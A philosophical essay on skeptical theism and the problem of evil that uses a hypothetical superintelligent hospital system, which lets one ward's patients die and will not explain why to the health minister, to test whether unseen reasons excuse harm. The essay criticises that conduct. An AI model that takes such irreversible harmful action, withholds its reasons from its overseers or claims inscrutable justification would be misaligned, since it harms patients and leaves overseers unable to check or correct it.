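In 1984, Wykstra proposed a test for such inferences, the condition of reasonable epistemic access (CORNEA). You may say, based on what you observe, that something appears to be absent only if it is reasonable to believe that you would probably observe something different if it were present. Whether that belief is reasonable depends on your faculties and how you have used them.

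Suppose you look around your lit living room from the doorway and see no elephant. An elephant would be too big to fit behind the sofa, and your eyes are good enough to notice one. The room would look very different if an elephant were there, so you pass the test and may conclude that there isn't one.

You also see no dust mites. A dust mite is pale, about a quarter of a millimetre long, and likely to be deep in the carpet, so the room would look the same even if there were ten thousand of them. You fail the test, because looking around gives you no evidence for or against mites. If you put a sample of the carpet under a microscope and still found none, you would have made better use of your faculties and might well pass.

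Alston's examples show that a person can see something clearly and still lack the knowledge to judge it. After searching his desk carefully, Alston can move from "so far as I can tell, Jones's letter is not here" to "it is not here". But he can't move from "so far as I can tell, this treatise on quantum mechanics is well done" to "it is well done", because he knows no quantum mechanics and could read every page without spotting any errors.

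Rowe therefore has to show that a good that justified the fawn's suffering would probably be, in Wykstra's word, "seeable". *Evidential Arguments from Evil* rightly treats this as the crucial issue between Rowe and Wykstra.

Several critics think CORNEA is faulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent whose day-care centre has reported every day for three months that her child slept at nap time. She reasonably infers that he will sleep today. But the past reports would be the same even if he stayed awake today, so the test as stated wrongly rules out her inference. Wykstra and others replied by restating the condition in terms of probability. Another worry is that you need a reason to believe an elephant would be visible, and if CORNEA applies to that reason too, you need a further one, and so on forever. Wykstra's defenders answer by restricting the test to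 evidence strong enough to move someone from doubt or disbelief to belief, which is what Rowe was trying to offer.

Other philosophers hold that if something seems true to you, you have some justification for believing it without passing any such test. If the fawn's suffering seems pointless, perhaps you may believe that it is. But this kind of justification is easily lost. You may believe your boss's explanation of a new policy until you remember how often she has misled you. Similarly, a skeptical theist can grant that the fawn's suffering initially gives us a reason to think it pointless, but say that we lose this reason once we consider how little of its point we would expect to see if it had one. These disputes affect the exact wording of the principle, but a glance at a carpet is still not a good reason to conclude that it has no mites.

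The test can also give different answers for different reasons. In the hospital, an infection dangerous enough to justify abandoning a ward would probably show up in blood samples. If doctors look for it and find nothing, they have fair evidence against that reason. They would have much weaker evidence against a reason that depended on how the next ten years of politics or weather would otherwise have gone. Someone who defends the system by appealing to unseen reasons has to give up each detectable reason that investigators rule out.

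### Why God's reasons might be hard to see

Even if we accept CORNEA, we can still ask why a justifying good should be hard to see, like a mite, rather than obvious, like an elephant. Bruce Russell and Wykstra discuss a comparison with the physical world. If God made the universe, he gave it a deep structure that is difficult to discover. We might then expect its moral structure to be deep too, with many important goods that we can't easily identify. The comparison makes hidden goods more believable, but the deep structure of the physical world also explains what we observe. A table is mostly empty space, yet it still holds up the plates, and physics can explain why. If morality is deep in the same way, we might expect the deeper goods to be related to the goods we know, and not to make them irrelevant.

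Alston does not rely on CORNEA. He points out that the claim that God has no reason for permitting some evil is a claim that nothing of a certain kind exists anywhere. He thinks we are justified in making it only if we are justified in ruling out every live possibility. He draws possible reasons from theodicies without endorsing any of them. One of his examples is Sam, an apparently decent man with a long and painful disease. Alston argues that we can't even rule out that Sam's illness was a punishment for his sins, because we know so little about other people's motives and attitudes. He admits that this suggestion would be absurd for the fawn.

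Alston gives six limits on human thought that make such possibilities hard to exclude.

1. We lack data about people's inner lives, the remote past and future, and any life after death.
2. Some of the facts are too complex for us to hold in mind together, as when we try to compare whole systems of natural law.
3. We have difficulty telling what is possible or necessary in the widest sense, such as whether there could have been living things like us under very different laws.
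4. We do not know the full range of possible reasons.
5. We do not know the full range of things that have value.
6. We are bad at weighing large, complicated wholes against each other.

One might object that we often deny that something exists without excluding every possibility. A mechanic can say there is nothing wrong with your brakes without ruling out a defect unknown to engineering, because she has a list of what goes wrong with brakes and long experience suggests that it is nearly complete. Alston argues that we have no such list of the reasons God might have. This seems to be the most important of his six limits, since the others might only make us slower or less certain in checking possibilities we already know about.

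Alston thinks we cannot tell whether any evils are gratuitous by using only our natural powers to trace how goods and evils are connected. This applies to believers too, so anyone who claims to know that every evil has a purpose must have learned it in some other way, such as from a revelation.

### Are the goods we know of a fair sample?

Rowe first argued that there seems to be no justifying good. He later argued from a sample: no good we know of would justify God in permitting the fawn's suffering, so probably no good at all would. Inferences of this kind are often reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gardener who has grown many varieties of hot pepper, from many places, and has never seen any of them flower in early spring. He can reasonably infer that no hot pepper does, but he would be foolish to infer this if he had grown only habaneros.

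In 2001, the philosopher Michael Bergmann replied with principles that he thinks atheists should accept too. According to Bergmann, we have no good reason to think that

- the possible goods we know of are representative of the possible goods there are;
- the possible evils we know of are representative of the possible evils there are;
- the ways we know of in which a good can depend on permitting an evil are representative of all such ways.

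"Representative" here means typical with respect to whether a good would justify God in permitting an evil. Bergmann says only that we can't tell whether our sample of goods is representative. We didn't pick the goods we know of at random, and we don't know what share of all goods they make up.

Bergmann's principles are plausible if we consider every good there might be, including goods enjoyed by beings wholly unlike us, but perhaps we needn't consider all of these. Many people believe it is wrong to let one creature suffer terribly purely for the benefit of others. If they are right, what justifies the fawn's suffering must include some good for the fawn, and we know a fair amount about what is good for deer. Bergmann could answer that we may be wrong about this constraint, or that the fawn might receive some good after its death that we can't imagine. Even so, his principles are harder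 to accept when we ask about the good of one familiar animal than about value in general.

The principle about connections is easier to accept and doesn't require any unfamiliar goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares God with a chess grandmaster. A novice knows that the grandmaster wants to win, but may not see how a given move helps, and some moves will seem not to help at all. Likewise, God's reason for allowing an evil might be an ordinary good, such as someone's happiness, that depends on the evil through a chain of events we can't follow.

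A superintelligence that knows far more than we do about causes will know many causal connections that we don't. It is much less clear that it would know of goods we have never heard of, because superior knowledge of facts does not guarantee superior moral insight. So if someone says that the hospital system let the patients die to save other lives in a way nobody can trace, we should take this more seriously than the suggestion that it was serving a value unknown to humans.

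### The parent and the child

Wykstra's most influential reason for expecting God's purposes to be hidden is a comparison with parents. A two-year-old with leukaemia cannot see why his father holds him still while a doctor pushes a needle into his spine, and nobody could explain leukaemia to him. If he could reason about this, he should not conclude that his father has no good reason, because he would not see the reason if there was one. Wykstra thinks we are in much the same position towards God, whose mind exceeds ours by far more than the father's exceeds the boy's. He also suggests that wiser and more capable parents plan more for goods in the child's distant future, so God might be aiming at goods much further off than we can see.

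The comparison with a parent works well as a reply to the noseeum inference, but the boy cannot use it to learn what sort of father he has. A child whose father hurt him out of cruelty would be equally unable to find a good reason. Children usually trust their parents because of how their parents behave the rest of the time.

Rowe points out that a loving father who has a reason for letting his son suffer also stays in the room, holds the boy's hand, and tells him that he is loved. Rowe argues that if God let us suffer for the sake of some good, he would tell us what the good was or, if that was impossible, at least comfort us. Yet many people suffer terribly without any sense that God is with them. Rowe thinks the comparison with parents, if taken seriously, gives us another reason to doubt that a loving God exists.

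Some believers say God has comforted them. Their experience may matter a great deal to them, but it doesn't explain why others who prayed for comfort felt nothing. If a father had two sick children and sat with only one of them, we would wonder why.

Bergmann gives a more general reply to Rowe's assumption that God's silence serves no greater good. If the goods we know of may not be representative of all goods, we have no more basis for assuming this about the silence than about the original suffering. The reply is consistent, and someone who accepts Bergmann's principles would find it hard to reject.

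The claim that unknown goods prevent us from predicting that God would comfort his children is harder to reconcile with Wykstra's comparison of God to a parent. Wykstra argues that we should expect God's reasons to be hidden, partly because wise parents plan for the distant future. He is predicting how God would act from how good parents act. If unknown goods prevent us from predicting comfort, they seem to prevent us from predicting distant plans as well. A skeptical theist can keep the gap between God's understanding and ours and drop the rest of the comparison, but she then has less reason to expect God's purposes to be hidden and can say only that they might be.

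Trent Dougherty's 2012 article *Reconsidering the Parent Analogy* returns to the comparison, and its subtitle calls the matter "unfinished business for skeptical theists". One remaining difficulty is that the size of the gap can also be used against the skeptical theist. The father can't explain leukaemia to a two-year-old because he can't make the child's mind grow faster, but an all-powerful God has no such limit and decided how much his children would be able to understand. Even if there was some good reason to leave our understanding as it is, God could still comfort us, since a child needs to understand very little to be comforted.

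A parent can also give a short, true account of a reason that is too complicated to explain in full. A parent who says "This will help you get better" leaves out nearly everything about leukaemia but tells the boy what the needle is for. The hospital system says that its reasons are too complex for a human to follow. That may be true of the details, but the system has not explained why it can't state the purpose of the deaths, such as stopping a disease or preventing a war. Since the system can talk to the minister whenever it likes, its silence is harder to excuse than the comparison with an infant suggests.

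### Predicting a better player

Writers on AI also describe a gap between minds. The science fiction author Vernor Vinge recalled that he never wrote the story he considered important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, derives from this what it calls Vinge's principle, that you can't predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, because if you could, you would be that smart yourself.

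The article's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could always predict its moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. So to make it a better player than themselves, its programmers had to give up the ability to predict its moves. They still knew that it would try to win. Against a much stronger chess opponent, we can often predict the result more confidently than the next move.

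Some people go further and say that we can't predict anything about the world after superintelligence. LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* notes that Vinge's argument doesn't rule out predictions based on a superintelligence's goals.

Arbital uses an imaginary second program to show how much our beliefs about a player's goals affect what we learn from a surprising move. Suppose you write down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make. In a position with 20 legal moves, you might have so little idea what it will play that you give each one 5%. The second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You then have the same probabilities for both programs' moves, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

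You also react differently when one of them makes a move that you thought unlikely. Deep Blue plays a move only if it estimates that the move gives it a better chance of winning than any other legal move, including the one you thought best. So when Deep Blue surprises you, you have reason to suspect that its move is stronger than you realised and that your own position is worse. If RandomBlue plays the same move, the lottery has probably produced a bad move, and you can expect to win sooner.

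An act that looks harmful can be like the surprising chess move. If we already knew that the hospital system was both highly competent and friendly, we would have reason to think the deaths brought some benefit we had missed. If we knew only that it was competent, we would have reason to think they served its goals, whatever those were. And if we thought it might have broken down, the deaths might have served no purpose. Great intelligence is therefore a reason to think that an agent had some motive for a strange act, but not that the motive justifies the act. People who say that a superior agent "must have had its reasons" often confuse having a motive with being justified.

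### Solutions we would not recognise

Vinge's principle is about prediction, and we can fail to predict something that we understand well afterwards. Most people who give up on a riddle, for example, see that the answer is right as soon as they hear it. The argument that a superior agent may have reasons we cannot see depends on a wider gap between the agent and us, where we would not understand its reasons even afterwards.

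Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable for us in some area when we can't hold all of its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, but not in the wider world, because he knows it won't knock over the table. A perfect noughts and crosses player isn't uncontainable even on the board, since any of us can learn to play perfectly too. An agent can also be uncontainable without being cleverer than us overall, if it searches among possibilities that humans find hard to think about.

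In the strong form, the agent knows facts that we don't and uses them to find strategies that we would not recognise as successful even if we glimpsed them in advance. Yudkowsky imagines people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but they could not tell from an unexplained sketch alone that an air conditioner would work, because they would not know the physics behind it. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* suggests that such surprises are more likely in a rich area with rules that we may not know, such as human psychology.

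Here the debate about AI comes closest to skeptical theism. Someone shown the system's complete plan for the ward might, like the householder with the sketch, see every line and still be unable to tell whether it would do any good. But the householder example works only while the machine is switched off, because anyone in the room would feel the cold air once it ran.

### Would we recognise the result?

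A novice watching a grandmaster give up her queen will probably think she has blundered. When she delivers checkmate a few moves later, he can confirm it himself by seeing that the king is under attack and checking each possible reply. The result gives him good reason to think better of the sacrifice, which he could not judge when she made it. If she takes him back through the moves, he may also see why it worked.

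We can recognise some moral results in this way. We know when a famine has ended or a patient has recovered, and we can see that people have stopped dying without understanding the new drug. Suppose the hospital system had predicted that abandoning one ward would lead to a cure for malaria within five years, the cure had arrived on time, and doctors could then trace how abandoning the ward had led to it. We would have learned something important, even if nobody could have followed the plan when it was made.

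A prevented harm is much harder to recognise. If the deaths in the ward prevented an epidemic, we would afterwards see only a year without one, and most years are like that whether or not anyone takes precautions. To give the system credit, we would need to know what would have happened otherwise. We can sometimes find out, for example if a neighbouring country did nothing and the disease spread there. But we cannot find out in this way what would have happened if God had saved the fawn, because we have no second universe to compare with ours.

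A game of chess also ends, whereas the effects of an act may continue for centuries, so defenders of a superior agent can always say that it is too early to judge. They could be right, and Christians who expect God's purposes to become clear only after death have a religious reason for saying so. But a company that said this about its hospital software, and would not name any time or outcome by which we could judge it, would give the minister no reason to believe the claim.

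Sacrificing a queen in chess also differs from abandoning the patients because the queen matters only as a means of winning. Once the game is won, there is nothing to regret. The patients mattered for their own sakes, so their deaths would still be a loss even if abandoning them led to a cure for malaria. Someone who judges acts by their results would have to count those deaths among the results, and a moral constraint might forbid abandoning the patients however good the outcome.

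Finally, a chess novice knows from the rules what counts as winning. The analogy therefore gives us some hope of checking the hidden connections Bergmann describes between evils and goods we already value, since we may eventually recognise such a good when it appears. It gives us very little hope of checking his unknown goods, because one could appear without our noticing that anything valuable had happened.

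### Could an AI find God's reasons for us?

If our difficulty is mainly that we know too little about causes, a superintelligence might remove it. It could trace the effects of the forest fire much further than we can and report whether any good depended on the fawn's suffering. Robert H. Wallace (2025) rejects this hope in *Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God*, arguing that any AI able to make the problem of evil tractable would probably be as opaque to us as the causal structure of the world itself, and that God and such an AI would both be alien intelligences to us.

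Mathematicians can check a computer's proof even if nobody understands how the computer found it. But it is hard to see how we could check an AI's report that the fawn's suffering was not gratuitous. The AI might show us a good that came from the fire, perhaps a rare plant whose seeds germinate only after burning. We could confirm that the plant grew, but we still wouldn't know that an all-powerful being needed the fawn to suffer to have the plant. To show this, the AI would have to consider everything such a being could have done instead. A report that the suffering was gratuitous would be no easier to check, since the AI would have to rule out every good that might have justified the suffering. In either case we would be relying on one superior agent's word to judge another, so Wallace seems to be right on this point.

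Wallace also thinks that information about causes would not be enough. He argues that for evils to be "defeated", we would need a relational understanding of why God permitted them, and he doubts that we or even our post-human descendants could have this with an inscrutable God. Philosophers usually call an evil defeated when it is not merely outweighed but has, roughly, a place in some larger good that makes sense of it. A grieving mother might accept an AI's report that her child's death had saved a thousand strangers, and still want to hear from God why he had allowed it. Answering Rowe's argument requires less than she wants, since a single adequate reason for each evil, known or unknown, would be enough.

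## How knowledge and power change what can excuse a harm

A hidden reason excuses a harm only if the agent could not have achieved the benefit without the harm. A surgeon may cut a patient open to remove a tumour because she has no painless way to remove it. If she operated despite having a pill that would dissolve the tumour without side effects, the benefit to the patient would be just as large, but it would no longer excuse the cut. So when someone says that a superior agent had its reasons, we should ask both what it knew and what else it could have done.

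### Missed reasons and avoidable harms

The more an agent knows, the more reasons it may have that we miss, which gives us grounds to doubt our own judgment of its actions. People who defend a superior agent usually mention only its knowledge. But a more powerful agent can avoid more harms, so if the agent is also very powerful, we have grounds to expect it to find a gentler method.

A harm is necessary for some good if every action available to an agent that would produce the good would also produce that harm, or another at least as bad. Giving the agent more options may make a necessary harm unnecessary, but never the reverse. So for any particular good, gaining power never gives an agent a new excuse for causing harm.

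Power can, however, make new goods possible, and some of these may come only with harm. For most of history nobody had a good reason to cut open a living person's chest, because it would have achieved nothing. Surgeons gained a reason when they learned to repair hearts. A superintelligence might similarly be able to pursue benefits that no human could, through harms that no human has had to consider. Greater power can't keep adding reasons for harm without limit, because an agent that could do anything logically possible would have to accept only those harms that are logically inseparable from some good.

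Greater knowledge can also weaken an agent's excuse for causing harm. A doctor who gives penicillin to an allergic patient has an excuse if nobody could have known about the allergy, but not if she knew. Knowledge also reveals alternatives, as when a chemist who understands a drug better works out how to remove its side effects. If a superintelligence knows enough to have reasons beyond our understanding, it probably also knows ways of avoiding harm that are beyond our understanding.

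### Mill on a creator who needs means

Mill made the point about power in *Theism*, an essay published posthumously in 1874. He was discussing the argument that living things are so well suited to their purposes that an intelligent being must have designed them. He thought this argument had some force, but that every sign of design was also evidence against an omnipotent designer. A designer chooses means to an end, and an agent needs means only if it can't achieve the end directly. For example, a person would need a machine to move his own arm only if he were paralysed.

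One reply is that God used visible mechanisms so that we would recognise his work. Mill answers that an omnipotent being who wanted us to know about him could simply make us aware of him, and could leave us with as much doubt as he liked.

Mill then considers the plea that God had wise but unknown reasons for leaving some good undone. He thinks this plea implies a limit on God's power, because it means that God postponed one good for a better one, and only a being who can't have both needs to do that.

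Mill rejects this plea for an omnipotent creator but accepts it for one with limited power. If the creator had to work under conditions he did not make, Mill considers it presumptuous to call him to account for the flaws in the result. Such a being must know more than we do, and we can't judge what he would have had to sacrifice to remove a particular flaw. The Spectator's review of October 1874 quoted a blunter version, in which Mill describes the lower animals as divided almost entirely into "devourers and devoured". He concludes that we can avoid attributing them to a demon only because we need not suppose that their maker had infinite power.

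A limit on the creator's power makes it possible that he is good, but does not show that he is. Mill warns that if a creator's work is our only evidence of what he intended, it is risky to suppose he intended something much better than what he made. The same warning applies to an AI company that excuses its product by citing constraints it can't identify.

### What can excuse an omnipotent being

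Mill goes too far when he says that if two goods are incompatible, an omnipotent creator must have willed them to be so. Most theists follow Aquinas and take omnipotence to mean the power to do whatever is logically possible. On this view, nobody decided that triangles would have three sides, and if one good logically rules out another, even God has to choose between them.

Yudkowsky illustrates the distinction in *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008) with Conway's Game of Life, a computer simulation in which the squares of a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a conscious creature out of these squares and torture it. An omnipotent God could prevent this by interfering with the computer's transistors. But he could not change what the rules produce from a given starting pattern, because that is a question of mathematics.

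On the traditional view, an omnipotent being has an excuse for a harm only if some good logically requires the harm itself or requires the being to leave the harm possible. Most human excuses fail this test. Dentists drill and surgeons amputate, for example, because of facts about teeth and gangrene that an omnipotent being could change.

The good must also be worth the harm. Forgiving an assault is possible only if the assault happened, but we don't encourage assaults to make more forgiveness possible. The best-known theodicies each name a good that is supposed to meet both conditions, and they have different implications for an agent whose power is great but finite.

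### Free will

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga presents the best-known modern argument from free will in *God, Freedom, and Evil* (1974). He thinks it is good that some creatures choose freely between right and wrong. He calls a choice free if neither the laws of nature nor God determines it in advance. If God made people choose rightly, they would not be choosing freely. So by creating free people, God makes wrongdoing possible, and whether they do wrong is up to them.

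In 1955 the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie asked why God didn't create people who always freely do the right thing. People sometimes freely do it, he argued, so it is logically possible that everyone always does. Plantinga replies that there may be possible worlds that God can't bring about. In his example, a mayor is offered a bribe. The mayor could freely refuse, but if he would in fact accept when left to himself, God can't both leave him free in that situation and get a refusal. Perhaps every person God could have created would do wrong at least once. If so, God could not have created a world with moral goodness and no wrongdoing.

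Plantinga calls this a defence rather than a theodicy. A defence describes a reason God might have, which need not be his actual reason or even a likely one. This is enough to answer the logical argument from evil, but much less effective against Rowe's evidential argument. A lawyer can point out that her client might have an identical twin who committed the robbery, but a jury with no evidence of a twin will not be persuaded.

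The difference matters when the argument is extended to natural evil. Floridi and Sanders explain in *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics* that philosophers usually distinguish moral evil, which humans produce through acts such as war and torture, from natural evil, such as earthquakes and diseases. Plantinga suggests that natural evils might result from the free choices of non-human spirits. In *St. Augustine's Free Will Theodicy and Natural Evil*, Allen (2003) develops this into an account in which Satan and other fallen angels could cause famines, earthquakes and floods in order to destroy our faith.

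This may be all that a defence needs as a bare possibility, but Mill's *Theism* contains an argument against it as an explanation. Mill points out that the processes that destroy living things also keep them alive. Oxidation makes bodies decay, yet no animal could survive even a minute without it. Nature therefore doesn't look like the work of two powers fighting each other. He adds that in popular Christianity God made the Devil and could crush him at any time, so the Devil gives God no excuse unless God has some further reason for tolerating him.

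Others argue that free will needs natural evil because a wrongdoer has to use natural means, as a poisoner needs poisonous substances. In *The possibility of a free-will defence for the problem of natural evil*, Mawson finds that such arguments fail, but offers his own argument that creatures with our kind of freedom must suffer some natural evil. Even if he is right, we would still need to know why there is so much of it and why it includes the burning of a fawn.

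A more practical objection is that people can choose freely even if they are stopped from carrying out their choice. A policeman who knocks the gun out of a murderer's hand has not abolished the murderer's free will. The British philosopher Richard Swinburne replies that we have serious responsibility for one another only if we can harm each other. This is a good reason not to prevent every harm, but it may not justify allowing the worst ones. Yudkowsky recalls that as a child he never expected God to fetch him lemonade, but did expect God to step in when things became sufficiently awful. He remarks that few loving parents would let a car run over their toddler to teach the child self-reliance.

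A superintelligence could use a modest version of the free-will plea. For example, it might let adults smoke because the decision is theirs. The plea doesn't apply to the hospital ward, because the patients never chose to go without treatment, and treating them would not have overridden anyone's decision.

Aslantatar (2025), in *A new problem of evil?*, asks whether the harm that AI systems cause is moral evil, natural evil or a third kind, "artificial evil". He also asks whether the autonomy of AI might be justified despite this harm, as some people think human free will is. But the free-will defence excuses whoever permits a wrong, not the wrongdoer. A murderer can't excuse himself by saying that freedom is valuable. At most, then, an AI's autonomy could excuse the people who built it and let it act, and they would have to show that this autonomy was worth the risk to others. The health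 minister gave the system control of the hospitals because she expected better care, not because she valued its autonomy.

### Soul-making

In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), the British philosopher John Hick argues that God wants people to develop good characters through their own choices, and that virtues acquired this way are worth more than virtues we might have had from the start. He thinks a world without danger or need would be useless for this purpose, because nobody could show courage if nothing were frightening, or be generous if everyone already had everything.

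This may not require real harm. Trainee firefighters can show courage in a burning building even if the instructor can put the fire out at any moment, provided the trainees don't know this. Hick's supporters can reply that a life of staged emergencies would be a kind of fraud. Similarly, Yudkowsky says in *Free to Optimize* (2009) that we can reasonably want to steer our own lives and not merely to believe that we do.

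The more serious difficulty is that suffering often fails to improve anyone. It leaves some people bitter or broken, and a baby who dies after a week in pain has had no chance to develop a character. Hick admits that there is far more suffering than soul-making seems to require. One of his replies is that suffering has to look haphazard, because if we could see that it always did the sufferer good, we would have no reason for compassion and would not hurry to help. He also believes that people keep developing after death until everyone has completed the process.

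The reply about compassion explains the baby's pain by its benefit to other people, which is hard to accept if we think a good God would care about the baby too. The defense then depends mostly on an afterlife. Hick has religious reasons for believing in one, but people who doubt that God exists usually doubt that too.

Yudkowsky thinks that a good superintelligence might hold back for reasons like Hick's. If someone claims to have built a benevolent superintelligence, its failure to produce a banana on request doesn't disprove the claim. Some parents help their children so much that the children never become strong, and a child with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund doesn't need to do very much. But Yudkowsky applies this reasoning only to small hardships. In the better future he hopes for, children might still burn a finger, but cars would never run them over. His reasoning comes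 nowhere near excusing a hospital system that lets patients die, because death ends their development and the system can't offer them another life in which to continue it.

### Regular laws of nature

In *The Existence of God* (1979), Swinburne argues that we can choose responsibly only if we know what our actions will do, and that we learn this by living in a world with regular laws. If fire burned people only when the burn served a good purpose, parents could not teach children to stay away from the stove. But the same laws that let fire warm a house also make it burn a fawn caught in a forest. Natural evils also show us how harm comes about. After seeing people die from eating certain berries, we know how to poison someone and how to prevent a poisoning.

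Swinburne argues that God has a reason not to simply tell us which berries are poisonous, because if he kept speaking to us, we would be too conscious of his presence to feel much temptation, and so would have less of a choice between good and evil. Similarly, a child is unlikely to steal biscuits while his mother is talking to him in the kitchen.

Critics also suggest that God could have chosen gentler laws, or made exceptions that nobody would notice. As Alston pointed out, we know too little to say whether very different laws could have supported life. But a quick death for the fawn would not have stopped anyone from learning about fire. Peter van Inwagen, another American philosopher, has replied to arguments of this kind that there may be no exact number of horrors that God's purposes require, so wherever God stopped intervening, he could have prevented one more. Any cut-off would then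 be arbitrary, just as a town that sets a speed limit of 30 miles an hour has no special reason to prefer it to 29. But this would not excuse a limit of 300, so van Inwagen's reply does not show that the amount of suffering we see is anywhere near what God's purposes need.

Swinburne also has to explain why God may let one creature suffer so that others can learn. He argues that God, who gave us life and everything else we have, has the kind of rights over us that parents have over their children, but to a greater degree. This argument doesn't apply to a superintelligence, which did not create us.

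It didn't write the laws of physics either, but it might have a good reason to act by predictable rules of its own. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky takes this idea from the legal practice of following precedent, which lets people make contracts and plans because they know how a court will rule. He observes that people don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes. They know gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, so they learn how it works and use it. The least damaging kind of help he can think of is a world with better rules that are stable and clear enough for people to use. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he pictures a beneficial superintelligence setting up such rules, fading into the background, and eventually vanishing when nobody needs it.

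A commenter on *Free to Optimize* doubted that rules could protect the complicated things humans care about and still be simple enough to apply without a mind. If applying them took a mind, we would be back under the control of an alien intelligence. Another commenter compared such rules with the decisions of judges, whose reasoning is also complicated, but whom we can predict because we think in much the same way. We could not rely on that similarity with a mind much cleverer than ours.

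The hospital system can't appeal to regularity anyway. People relied on the rule that a hospital treats the sick. The system broke that rule for one ward without notice, when following it would have saved the patients.

### The defeat of horrors

The American philosopher and Episcopal priest Marilyn McCord Adams thought theodicies paid too much attention to the world as a whole and too little to the people whose lives are ruined. In *Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God* (1999), she defines a horrendous evil as one that gives a person who suffers or commits it reason to doubt whether their life could be a great good to them on the whole. Examples include slow death by starvation and being forced to choose which of one's children will live. Adams argues that God is good to such a person only if he defeats the evil within that person's own life, whatever he may do for everyone else.

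Adams, who writes as a Christian, thinks a close relationship with God can defeat a horror. This relationship is so great a good that no ordinary good or evil can compare with it, but to defeat the horror and not merely outweigh it, God has to make the horror part of the relationship. She suggests that because God suffered on the cross, victims may come to see their own suffering as something they shared with him, and may no longer wish it had not happened.

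The other theodicies say that the good needs the harm, but Adams does not claim that people must go through horrors to be close to God, or that she knows why God permits them. So a critic can object that she has described how God makes amends but not why he was justified in permitting the horrors. If a rich man cripples a boy and then raises him so lovingly that he is glad to be alive, the man still should not have crippled him. Part of Adams's answer is that God has no obligations to creatures, so we should ask whether he is good to them, not whether he has broken a rule. This is unlikely to satisfy people who agree with Mill about the word "good", because they would consider the crippling before calling the rich man good to the boy.

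Wallace sets a higher standard in *Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God*, since he thinks the defeat of an evil requires us to understand why God permitted it. A superintelligence would struggle to meet either standard. It might heal survivors, and perhaps help them make sense of what happened, but it can do nothing for the dead, and nobody has reason to regard friendship with a hospital system as incomparably better than any other good. Adams's condition is still useful, because improving care for an entire country would not make the system good to the people in the ward.

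### The limits of a superintelligence

Few of the excuses in the theodicies are therefore available to a superintelligence, but it has others. *Theism* lists three things that might limit a creator's power, all of which could also apply to a machine: opposition from other intelligent beings, unsuitable materials, and not knowing how to do better.

Physics limits what even a very powerful agent can do. Barta mentions that no heat engine can be perfectly efficient and that matter cannot reach the speed of light. But the laws of thermodynamics don't excuse fuel wasted through a leaking pipe. Mill noticed a similar problem with excusing the creator. We might excuse the frailty of the human body by supposing that nobody could have made anything sturdier from flesh, but we can't tell from the body alone whether its maker had reached that limit.

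A lack of time can also excuse a harm. If a system discovers a lethal infection an hour before a ferry docks, it may have to keep everyone on board, including people who need a hospital. Faster thinking makes such emergencies less common but doesn't eliminate them, because a vaccine still takes time to make after it has been designed. The excuse is also temporary, so the system may have no right to keep people on board a week later, after supplies and doctors have arrived.

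Rivals are a more plausible excuse for a superintelligence than for God. A hostile government or another AI might be just as clever as the superintelligence, and might react to whatever it does. Having a rival can also be a reason for secrecy, which the other limits usually aren't. If the hospital system had told the minister about a planned attack, the attackers might have found out that they had been discovered. Even then, the system could have told her in confidence that there was an enemy, or explained itself once the danger had passed.

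Respect for human choice differs from these excuses because the agent could prevent the harm but has a reason not to. Barta raises the possible conflict between surveillance and freedom. A superintelligence might be able to prevent nearly every crime by watching everyone all the time, but most of us would not want it to. This excuse does not weaken as the agent becomes more powerful, and it may become more important.

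An agent can help people more while still respecting them. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000, predicts that you will earn $999,750, and gives you the missing $250. You seem to have made almost all of the money yourself, but if you had done nothing, the AI would have given you the full million, so your effort made no difference to whether you reached it. A second AI gives everyone a flat $1,000,000 and then leaves them alone. You end up with $1,999,750, and every dollar you earned made you a dollar richer. The second AI has given you far more and controlled you less. Similarly, a hospital can cure its patients and then let them live as they like, so concern for human independence is no reason to withhold the cure.

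### Warning, consent and compensation

An agent that can't prevent a harm can often still do something about it. A seismologist who can't stop an earthquake can still warn the people who live near the fault, which takes very little power. His inability to stop the earthquake doesn't excuse him if he fails to warn them.

Consent can change whether an act wrongs someone. The same surgical cut that treats a willing patient is an assault on an unwilling one. Human officials in a crisis often have no time to ask thousands of people what they want. A superintelligence that could talk to every patient at once would rarely have that excuse, although some patients might be unconscious or too young to answer. In the ward, some patients might have agreed to stay in isolation, or even to go without treatment, if the system had told them they might infect their families. Greater power does not settle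 what the system may do when people refuse, which is a question about moral constraints.

An explanation would also have allowed other people to look for a better plan. Even if humans can't follow every detail, a nurse may know of an empty building across the road where the patients could have stayed. (Whether the system owed them an explanation even if it could not have changed the outcome is a separate question.)

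Being able to compensate a victim does not by itself excuse a harm. Someone rich enough to replace your car would still be wrong to crash into it to save himself a minute, because the crash was unnecessary. Compensation matters more when the harm was unavoidable and the agent can make the victim's life better afterwards. God would have an advantage here, since he could compensate people after their deaths, whereas a superintelligence could help only the patients' families.

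These options mean that one excuse is rarely enough. Suppose the system had to let the patients die to prevent an epidemic. It would still have to explain why it didn't warn or ask them, and why it won't tell the minister about the threat even now.

### The hospital system as its power grows

Suppose the hospital system has three versions. The first has only the present staff and supplies. The second can produce new drugs within a day and has robots that can nurse patients. The third can do nearly anything physics permits. Their makers might offer these excuses for the deaths.

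| Excuse | Present staff and supplies | New drugs and robots | Nearly anything physics permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had no treatment to give | False, since the drugs were there | False | False |
| It misread the test results | Possible | Less likely, since it can easily repeat the tests | Very unlikely |
| The patients had a lethal infection | Possible, if nobody could isolate and treat them safely | Weak, since robots could treat them in isolation | Almost certainly fails |
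| A rival would have done something worse if they had lived | Possible | Possible, but the rival must be stronger | Possible only if the rival has comparable power |
| The patients refused treatment | Holds if true | Holds if true | Holds if true |
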